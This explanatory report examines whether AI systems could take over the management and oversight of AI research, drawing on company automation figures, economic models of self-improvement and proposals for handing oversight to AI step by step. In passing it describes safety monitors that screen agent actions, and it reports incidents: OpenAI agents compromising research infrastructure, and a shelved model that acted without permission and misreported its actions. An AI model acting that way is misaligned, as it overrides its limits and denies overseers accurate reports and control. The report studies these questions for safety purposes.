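# Whether AI systems can take over the management and oversight of AI research in an intelligence explosion

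## What managers and overseers do in AI research, and why it matters for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, in which AI systems do AI research and each improvement helps them find the next one sooner. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines whether this could happen through software improvements alone, with no new computer chips. In its model, a growing supply of AI labour (work done by AI systems in place of people) speeds progress up, while diminishing returns slow it down because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Based on the past rate of software progress and the growth in the number of researchers, Forethought concludes that the first effect is likely stronger, and that the first systems able to automate all of AI research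 and development could lead to far more capable ones within months. These gains might still come more slowly because a fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and because training a new generation of models can take months.

Forethought's model starts from AI systems that could do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Some of those workers write code and run experiments. Others decide which experiments are worth running, coordinate dozens of people, and judge whether a promising result is real. If AI systems took over only the coding and the experiments, the rest of the work would still move at human speed. So it matters a lot whether AI systems can also choose the projects, organise the work and supervise one another, and whether it would be safe to let them.

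### From an idea to a release

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn to program better if it trained on easy examples before hard ones. Someone has to decide whether to give the idea computing time ahead of other ideas, which version to try first, and when to give up on it. This is project selection, and researchers often call skill at it research taste.

If the idea is chosen for testing, the next step is object-level research, which means writing code, running experiments and analysing results towards a goal someone else has set. In this example, that means sorting the text by difficulty, training one small model on the sorted text and another on the same text in random order, and comparing how well the two models can program.

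The researcher also has colleagues. One team is changing how the company filters its training text, another is rewriting the programming test, and all of them want the same computers. Someone has to coordinate them by dividing the work, allocating the computers, combining the results, and stepping in when two changes that each help on their own do harm together.

Verification is the job of establishing that a particular output or claim is right. Suppose the model trained on sorted text scores higher. The gain could come from a bug, test questions that slipped into the training text, or luck. An effect that holds in a small model may also disappear in a large one.

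The last role is final authority, the power to commit the company or to stop it. Someone decides whether the new ordering goes into the core training run, the long and expensive run that produces the company's next main model. Months later, someone decides whether that model is fit for release.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a similar account of the company's own work. Researchers there design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the winning ideas into a core run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the entire loop.

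Management consists of project selection and coordination. Oversight consists of verification, which means checking that work is correct and within its authorised purpose, and final authority, which is the power to correct or stop it. An AI manager is an AI system that directs the work of other AI systems, and an AI overseer is one that checks their work or conduct. In a real company these roles overlap, and one senior researcher may do all five kinds of work.

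Careers in AI companies tend to progress from object-level research towards management. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of the work at three levels of seniority. A new employee is told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one is told that the network slows down under heavy load and has to work out how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic reports that its Claude models can now match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in their judgement about which goals to pursue.

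### Can it, can anyone tell, and will people let it

There are three separate questions about automating a task: whether an AI system can do it, whether people can know that the system did it well, and whether people choose to let the system do it. People often conflate them when arguing about automated research.

In Anthropic's test of code optimisation, Claude does the task well and people can verify that it does. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The result is measured by timing the code and running a fixed set of checks, so nobody has to trust the model's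 opinion of its own work.

The quality of a choice of research direction is hard to measure, because the payoff may arrive months later and the company never finds out what the rejected projects would have produced. An AI system might make such choices very well for some time before anyone had good grounds to believe it, or it might make them poorly while sounding convincing.

Companies may not let AI systems do all the work they are capable of. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it restricted them even though they were as skilled as before. It shut down the service on which it trained them, restored it with tighter controls, and for two weeks paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy. A busy company can also approve work that nobody has properly examined. *Measuring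 AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that companies track both how much of their research AI systems carry out and the gap between the oversight this work needs and the oversight it gets.

### Delegating to someone who knows more

Economists have long studied a general form of this difficulty, the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. For example, the owner of a shop cannot see how hard the manager works. If sales fall, the manager knows whether the cause was idleness or a bad season, but the owner does not.

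The problem arises only when a manager's goals differ from the owner's and the owner cannot judge the work directly. An owner has little reason to watch a manager who wants the same things, and an owner who can judge the work can simply pay for good results. Partial remedies include tying pay to outcomes, hiring auditors, asking for references, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit.

An AI agent is in some ways easier to supervise than an employee. A company can record what the agent does, test it in the same situation a thousand times, and retrain it if it behaves badly. The company can also screen the agent's actions before they take effect, which employees would not tolerate for long. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a monitor at Anthropic that checks every action of the company's research agents, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. In August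 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

Other differences make the problem worse. An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, so the usual incentives may not work on it. Its aims, if it has any, come from training, and its developers cannot inspect them directly. Those aims may differ from what the developers intended, which researchers call misalignment. There are also too many agents for people to review their work closely. In August, Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time. A second Anthropic monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots, which vary more among human employees, and an AI overseer built on a similar model may share them too.

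An AI overseer is itself an agent, so appointing one does not solve the principal-agent problem. People still need some reason to trust the overseer, and if it understands the work better than they do, they face the same problem with it that they had with those it oversees.

### Why a small human share matters so much

Suppose AI systems do most of the work of research and people keep a small part of it, say the choice of projects and the final check. How much does the small part slow things down? Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives a first answer. If a share *s* of the work stays at human speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, then

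speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If humans spend 10 days of a 100-day project on management and oversight, and AI systems do everything else 50 times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 1.8. The project then takes 11.8 days, a speed-up of about 8.5 times. Even faster AI systems would add little, because the 10 human days would remain and limit the speed-up to 10 times.

If people hand over nine of their ten days of management and oversight to AI systems, the human share falls to 1%, the AI part takes 1.98 days, and the project finishes in just under three days. The speed-up is now about 34 times, with a ceiling of 100. The pace has quadrupled, although the AI systems work no faster than before. This gain is why AI managers and overseers appeal to anyone in a hurry. It is also much of the reason they worry anyone who thinks those last days of human work keep the process safe.

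The law simplifies how a research company works. It treats the human share of the work as fixed, but agents that produce more work also produce more to check, and Anthropic already reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. The law also assumes that the human and AI parts happen one after the other. But a manager can think about one project while agents work on five others, which raises output even if no single project finishes sooner.

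AI research also needs computing power, and a training run takes as long as the computers take, however quickly somebody wrote its code. How much faster labour speeds up overall progress is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would require productivity gains about ten times larger than those it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and its author guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. On both estimates, overall progress speeds up less than labour does.

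### How far delegation has gone

Until recently, outsiders had to infer the state of automation from benchmarks, which cover the tasks that are easiest to score. In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI proposed a list of the tasks that make up AI R&D. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* is modelled on O\*NET, the US database that economists use to break occupations into tasks. It lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5.

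| Level | What AI contributes | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Meaningful speed-ups on parts of the task | Drive most of it and review all of it |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
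| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in oversight. At level 4, AI does nearly all the object-level research, but people still steer it and sign off on it. At level 5 they no longer do either. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the wording of level 4 sets no standard for how well the supervisor understands the work. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like today's human workflow, which a list of human tasks would miss.

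Anthropic applied the scale to itself in September 2026. It reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and that more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, which puts about two thirds of it at level 3. None has reached level 5, where an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. The share Claude leads was less than 1% in February according to Mint, and 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, so nearly all of the rise took place within about half a year.

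The 26% should be treated with caution because Anthropic's own models made the ratings, from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude was in effect grading its own contribution. Records of who did the work are also a poor guide to who did the thinking, since people settle many decisions in conversations that aren't recorded. The evaluators whom Anthropic plans to embed in the company may provide an outside check. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, they are to have access to systems and data comparable to that of employees.

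OpenAI used a different measure and got a similar result. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person several days. In mid-August its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at list prices. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and does not mean that the agents could replace three researchers.

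The agents also often needed human help. In the six months before the announcement, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. That count excludes failures, so the agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. The figure comes from OpenAI's automated classifier and covers only tasks whose outcome the company could establish, so it is weak evidence about work whose success is hard to judge.

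When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This may understate how much planning the agents do, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI says explicitly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. That would change if OpenAI meets its goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

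Google DeepMind claims less for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The company has two warning thresholds for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it, and the model's documentation lists both as not reached, according to an October 2026 report by the forecasting site FutureSearch.

More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that the human share of the work is shifting towards managing AI. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises an October report in which the company said that total agent hours had overtaken human hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give an instruction, a decision or an approval. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn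 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An idle agent costs little, so the waiting does not prove that research is being held up by the same proportion, but it is consistent with human attention having become scarce at the company while object-level work is plentiful.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, gave an outside estimate of the overall effect in November, after Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025 on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR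 attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, with much uncertainty, and found that staff used the models mainly as assistants.

In informal polls, some Anthropic employees put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. People tend to overestimate such gains, as Anthropic acknowledged about an earlier staff survey. But even if every employee were right, we would expect from Amdahl's law that the company would speed up less than the individuals. METR cautioned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take more of the estimate on trust than usual.

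## Two views on whether AI managers and overseers would remove the human limit on speed

Researchers disagree about how long the need for people to choose projects and check results would limit the pace of AI research. On the first view, AI systems will take over management and oversight soon after they take over coding and experiments, because management and oversight are also cognitive work. Only computing power and the difficulty of the remaining problems would then limit speed. On the second view, people will have to do the judging for much longer and it will stay scarce, so each improvement in AI labour will add less than the one before. Both views are about speed, so someone can accept the first and still think that handing over control would be a terrible idea.

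### Management as one more kind of cognitive work

Research managers read reports, compare options, write instructions and make decisions. None of this requires a body, and people who hold the first view see no reason why AI systems would learn to write code but never learn to manage research. Anthropic suggests that AI systems may lack research taste for a time and then acquire it, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny and working out what another person believes. It adds that AI rarely advances through great insights. Researchers usually scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, so even a mediocre AI manager might be able to direct much of the work. But Anthropic also says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the judgement needed to choose goals.

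The best-known models of an intelligence explosion assume that AI systems can take over management. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's model for Forethought starts from AI that can replace any remote research worker, including managers. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI systems can do every job, and do not try to show that the systems can manage. They also describe only what would happen "by default", if companies pursue their short-term interests and social factors do not slow them down, and they say that powerful people might coordinate on something else.

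A sequel, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), puts numbers on the scenario. For every human researcher, the company now has 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Write *S* for the level of AI software, *L* for research labour and *C* for the computing power available for experiments. The model then has three equations:

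*L* = *dS*

*R* = (*bL*)^*α* × (*cC*)^(1 − *α*)

growth in *S* per unit of time = *a* × *R*^*λ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

The letters *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are constants. In the first equation, labour grows in step with software, because AI does all the research and better software means more and better AI researchers. The second combines labour with experiments into a total research input, *R*. In the third, *λ* accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel, and *β* accounts for improvements becoming harder to find.

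These equations don't include human beings. Forethought explicitly assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand the new developments, make sure that they are safe or assess the legal risks. Even then, 900 times as much labour makes software progress only about 8 times faster at first, on Forethought's median estimate, because the supply of computers for experiments stays fixed and parallel researchers get in each other's way. From there, Forethought gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. It warns that guesswork heavily influences these figures. They are a useful estimate of how much faster research could go without a human limit, but they are not evidence that the limit will disappear.

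In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who is known for interviewing AI researchers, describes how AI managers might work in a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems. He thinks people focus too much on how clever each system would be and overlook what a company could do by copying it. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, cannot personally supervise 200,000 employees, so he depends on tens of thousands of middle managers and on filtered reports. Google could run as many copies of an AI Pichai as it had chips for. The copies could review every proposed change to the company's code and write the strategy for every product, and a central copy could absorb what all the others had learned.

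Patel's example applies readily to an AI company. A human research director may see one slide about a project that took a team three months, while an AI director could read every log of every experiment. The human director doesn't have time to do this, but an AI director would need only enough computing power, which a company can buy. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year to run a single AI chief executive, because its decisions would be so valuable.

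He says he is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. Like Forethought, he assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can. He sees two limits that copying would not remove. The first is that a company's internal plans can drift from reality unless something outside corrects them, as profits and losses do in a market. In AI research, much of that correction comes from how well a finished model works for its users, which takes time to learn however fast the managers think. The second is the principal-agent problem. Copies of one manager might all work towards the same end, but shareholders would know as little as they do now, while the AI managers would know everything about the company.

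By October 2026, people had some experience of agents that organise themselves. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that he had made a fairly large mistake. For the past year he had told readers that people would have to design organisations of AI agents carefully, much as they build companies, and that working out how would take time. He now believes that organising work is one more thing AI can learn. He changed his mind because a group of thousands of OpenAI agents had worked on a famous mathematical problem with very little structure imposed by people. He had also seen agents organise themselves on a small scale. OpenAI's coding agent started three helper agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for his newsletter, and thirteen helpers when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

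Mollick argues that much of management exists to solve problems that come from employing humans. Employees want promotions and protect their own areas of responsibility. They forget or choose not to share what they know, and each can keep in touch with only a limited number of colleagues. AI agents have far fewer of these problems, so they need less management.

This is good evidence about coordination but weaker evidence about the other parts of a manager's or overseer's job. OpenAI set the goals for its agents, and a proof is either valid or not, whereas most research results are open to interpretation. Mollick himself says he does not know how well self-organising agents handle the long, unglamorous work that fills most of an organisation's time. Like Patel, he thinks the principal-agent problem reappears between the agents as a group and the people they work for. His example is GPT-6.1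 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after the model acted without permission in tests and misreported what it had done.

### Judging as the scarce input

The second view is that as research becomes easier to do, the people who judge it become the scarce resource. Similarly, if a newspaper had a machine that wrote a thousand articles a day and one editor who could read thirty, it could print only thirty articles a day that somebody had read, even if it got a better machine.

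This has happened at Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, and in the second quarter the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But reviewers have to read weak code as well as good, so the count may reflect their workload better than it reflects productivity. Human code review became a new bottleneck. Project selection became one too, because employees working with the models produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

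Anthropic then gave some of the reviewing to an automated Claude reviewer, which now reads every proposed code change before it can merge. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Supporters of the first view can point out that the company met a human bottleneck and soon gave part of the job to an AI system, which found mistakes that excellent engineers had missed. But the other two thirds of those bugs would still have got through, so the reviewer is a valuable addition to human review, but a company would be rash to rely on it alone.

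A general theory in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) also supports the second view. It compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on experienced people's time and on how long it takes to find out whether a decision was right. The result is a growing difference between what agents can carry out and what people can afford to check, which Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap. They think it explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were the first AI products to spread widely, since users can judge their output within seconds.

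Research tasks differ greatly in how much they cost to verify. The kind of code optimisation that Anthropic tests falls in what Catalini and colleagues call the "safe industrial zone", where automation is cheap and verification is affordable. A new model design that pays off only in very large training runs falls in the "runaway risk zone", where automation is cheap but verification is unaffordable. Agents may soon be able to propose hundreds of such designs, but properly testing even one would take a great deal of money and time. Catalini and colleagues argue that even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would hold back growth.

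They also expect the supply of good human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so companies that automate junior jobs stop training the experts they will need later. This matters less for an intelligence explosion that lasts a year or two than for an economy that changes over decades, because today's experts would still be there. They would, however, have to keep up with systems that change every few months.

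An obvious reply is that AI can do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues answer that the AI worker and the AI checker would share blind spots, which would give people false confidence. Much of the dispute depends on whether they are right. Their conclusion follows easily from their starting assumption that verification is a human cost. If AI checkers made sufficiently different mistakes from AI workers, much of the cost of verification would depend on computing power and would fall along with the cost of everything else. Catalini and colleagues also describe ways to make human checking go further, such as software that condenses an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can take in quickly, and AI practice exercises that help train experts faster.

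A shortage of checking does not necessarily slow a company down, because the company can skip the checks. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards using unverified work, which would sharply raise measured output while hidden faults accumulate. In research, some of those faults would cause delays later, because new experiments build on old results and a false result can mislead many agents. Still, a company could move very fast for a while before it noticed the faults.

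Nathan Lambert, who has worked on training language models, argues that how AI companies operate also limits speed. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single metric, while the best researchers balance many goals at once. He thinks more than 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later stage that turns a raw language model into a useful product, lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

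His next reason is that supervisors run out of useful work to assign. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem before long. Agents built on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so adding more of them leads to more repetition.

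Finally, the research leaders above both the human researchers and the AI systems decide who gets computing power. Lambert does not think this slows research much, but he expects it to continue however good the models become. He made the point more strongly in April 2025, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, where he thought it unlikely that companies so short of computing power would let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of it freely.

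Lambert's point about thinking up tasks has become outdated the fastest. If agents can divide a large goal among themselves, as Mollick now believes, nobody has to write 400 assignments each morning. Lambert's worry about repetition is harder to dismiss, because agents can organise themselves smoothly and still duplicate one another's ideas. Such duplication affects the parallelisation ceiling, the largest amount of research effort that can be productive at one time. The shortage of computers has little to do with how well AI systems manage, and it gives human leaders a reason to keep deciding who uses the computers.

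### How economists model a human bottleneck

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure how much a human bottleneck matters. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which a result changes when one of its inputs rises by 1%. If 1% more capable AI leads to 0.5% more research progress, the elasticity is 0.5. Three elasticities determine whether the acceleration sustains itself:

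*e*₁ + *e*₂ × *e*₃ > 1

The first, *e*₁, measures how much existing algorithms help researchers find new ones, and it is low if they find the easy ideas first. The second, *e*₂, measures how much increases in AI capability add to the discovery of new algorithms. The third, *e*₃, measures how much improvements in algorithms raise AI capability. The product *e*₂ × *e*₃ is the strength of the loop in which AI improves AI.

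*e*₂ reflects the role of people in research. If AI can do only some parts of research, perhaps because it lacks taste, then people and AI systems are complements, meaning that a company needs both and more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. As the AI part improves, the human part increasingly limits research as a whole, and *e*₂ falls.

In the 100-day project with ten days of human management and oversight, further speedups help less as the AI systems get faster. When the systems work at the same speed as people, making them 1% faster speeds up the whole project by about 0.9%. When they are already ten times faster, another 1% adds only 0.47%, and when they are fifty times faster, it adds 0.15%. In this simple example, handing nine of the ten human days to AI managers and overseers would raise that last figure to 0.66%, more than quadrupling the benefit of each further improvement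 in AI.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate where the real world stands. They regroup the condition into a product of three numbers, which has to be greater than 1:

return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5, based on how scores rise with the computing power used in training. The condition therefore holds if one more point of capability raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition it would have had to make Anthropic's research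 about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that they get about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about the estimated rate. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

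The 9% is probably too high as an average for those 16 points. The survey very likely overstates the gain, and it covers only human labour, one of the inputs to research. But the gain per point is probably rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence on this number. The safest reading is that AI progress had probably not become self-sustaining by the time they wrote, and that nobody can say with confidence how far it was from that point.

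We cannot tell from this calibration whether human management keeps the figure below 15%. People chose the projects and judged the results throughout the period, so the 9% reflects any delay they caused. But slow experiments, a shortage of computers or agents that make too many mistakes would also lower the figure. The calibration also does not predict what AI managers would achieve, because handing management to AI would change the elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues are estimating. They leave two of the most relevant topics, research taste and how companies decide what to automate, to future work.

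The theory behind the calibration, which is more helpful here than the numbers, implies that replacing every human researcher would not be enough for an intelligence explosion. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress can still fade if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough, or if computing power or data runs short. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Full automation isn't necessary in the model either. Progress could accelerate with a fixed number of people still involved, provided they did not waste too much of what AI added.

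Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this last condition explicit. In his model, improvements amplify one another when

*χa*/*σ* > 1

where *a* is the potential boost from better AI to later research, *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder, and *χ* is the share of the potential boost that survives review, testing and integration into the next system. If *a* is one and a half times *σ*, then more than two thirds of the boost has to survive. A company full of human reviewers can meet this condition if they evaluate and integrate AI contributions efficiently, while a fully autonomous company can miss it if most of its output fails evaluation. Burtsev also notes that human review can become a tighter limit as output rises. People who are fast enough for today's agents may therefore be too slow for the next ones.

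An early year of rapid progress would not settle the dispute, because the first view predicts it and the second allows for it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to verify, such as making models run more efficiently, and less where verification takes many, such as designing new architectures. Progress could therefore speed up for a while, then stall when the remaining problems are ones AI does not help with.

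### Anthropic's three scenarios

In the first of three possible futures that Anthropic describes, AI capabilities stop improving. This might happen because the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one does not come from more data and computing power, in which case the second view would be right in a strong form. But progress could also stall for lack of chips or electricity, which would not be evidence about whether AI can manage research. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure has continued to improve. That argument is weaker for judgement about research goals, which is among the hardest abilities to measure.

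In the second scenario, AI systems do most of the work of AI development while people continue to set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading toward this scenario. People still limit the pace, as the second view predicts, but it is very fast. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

If each person were responsible for the work of 100 to 1,000 people and spent eight hours a day checking it, they would have between about thirty seconds and five minutes to check a day of one person's work. Nobody can check research properly at that speed. People would have to check a small sample and leave the rest to AI systems, and Anthropic expects people and AI to build systems together for verifying AI output. So a company could formally keep people in charge of directions and results while depending on AI for most of the judging.

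In the third scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic says that the pace would then depend entirely on the available computing power, and that people would move most of their effort to overseeing and verifying a growing "virtual lab" run by AI. Both statements can be true only if the lab does not wait for human approval, because waiting would make its pace depend on human speed too. But if the lab carries on while people check its work, they may find a serious problem only after the lab has built a lot of other work on it. The third scenario therefore comes closest to the first view, but it leaves open how much power the human overseers would have.

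### Limits of ability and limits of choice

The difference between what AI systems can do and what people let them do matters for both views. Forethought assumes that nobody chooses to pause to understand new developments, while Lambert doubts the abilities of agents that can improve only one number. Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. People might still do automatable research because of regulation or because companies are slow to change.

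A limit of ability weakens as the models improve, but a limit of choice can last long after the models are good enough, or end suddenly if a company's leaders change their minds. Keeping a limit of choice also takes up a larger share of a project's time as AI systems get faster. In the 100-day project, the ten human days grow from a tenth of the total time to about 85% once AI systems do everything else fifty times faster, so anyone who wants to save time will look first at those ten days.

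Competition adds to this pressure. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a pause by one company alone would accomplish much less and mostly change who leads. A limit that one company chooses for itself is therefore fragile, but it might last much longer if all the leading companies shared it.

Leaders might also keep people in charge only because they can't show that an AI manager is good enough. That is a choice too, and better evidence could change it even if the AI didn't improve. Much of the second view's argument about the time and effort verification takes applies here.

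The two views disagree on three factual questions. One is whether judgement about research goals improves with training as other skills have, even though feedback on it is slow and rare. Another is whether agents can organise messy work with many competing goals as well as they organise work on a single clear problem. Recent experience with coordination favours the first view more than Lambert expected in March 2026. The third is how often an AI checker misses the same errors as the AI worker it checks. The second view has the stronger argument on this question for now, because Anthropic's own reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents.

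The two views also differ on what the people who control the computers will do, and even supporters of the second view disagree with each other about this. Lambert expects research leaders to keep control of large amounts of computing power, however good the models become. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies into relying on work that nobody has verified.

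## Two views on whether oversight can safely be handed over

A company in a hurry could hand oversight to AI systems before anyone knew whether this was safe. Researchers disagree about whether people could ever have good grounds for handing it over. Supporters of stepwise handover think people can build these grounds gradually, by checking a system they can still evaluate, using it to help check a slightly stronger one, and repeating this until AI systems do most of the checking. Critics reply that people cannot verify the most important step, when they stop being able to follow the work themselves.

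Most of this debate is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It may be the riskiest kind of research to hand over, because a mistake can lead people to trust the wrong AI overseer.

### Where the idea of stepwise handover comes from

In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, people judge what an AI system does, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system trains on those predictions as its reward. This stops working when the output is too long or too technical for people to judge. In recursive reward modelling, people would have AI helpers for judging such output. Someone who wants a system to write a good novel cannot read thousands of drafts, but helpers could summarise the plot and check the language. People would first train the helpers in the same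 way, on smaller tasks they could judge directly. Leike and colleagues assumed that judging a result is usually easier than producing it.

A team at OpenAI that included Leike tried a related method in 2021. Its model summarised short passages of a book and then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the whole book. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to pursue the broader idea. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run many copies of it, and use them to align more capable systems.

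Later that year the team published an experiment in which a strong model learned from the mistake-ridden answers of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The strong model often did better than its supervisor but usually worse than when it learned from correct answers. In May 2024 Leike and Sutskever left and OpenAI dissolved the team, ending the plan before anyone could find out whether it would work. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues report in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents now do research aimed at raising the score the team invented to measure the experiment's results.

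By 2024 reliance on AI judgement had also entered the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) listed four kinds of argument a developer could make. The first three were that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls are strong enough to prevent one, and that the system is trustworthy despite its abilities. The fourth, deference to credible AI advisors, was for AI systems much more powerful than those of the time.

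### The case for earning trust in steps

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI will speed up capabilities research while safety research still has to wait for people. His first goal is an "alignment MVP", an AI system that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that this is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, an aligned AI far more capable than any person. If people could build the superintelligence on their own, they could also build the weaker system and let it help with the rest. They might also be able to build the weaker system even if they could not build the superintelligence on their own.

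Carlsmith sets three conditions. People have to be able to evaluate the research. They have to either prevent scheming, in which an AI system pursues a hidden objective, or find a way to get sound research from systems that may be scheming. They also have to commit enough time, computing power, data and staff.

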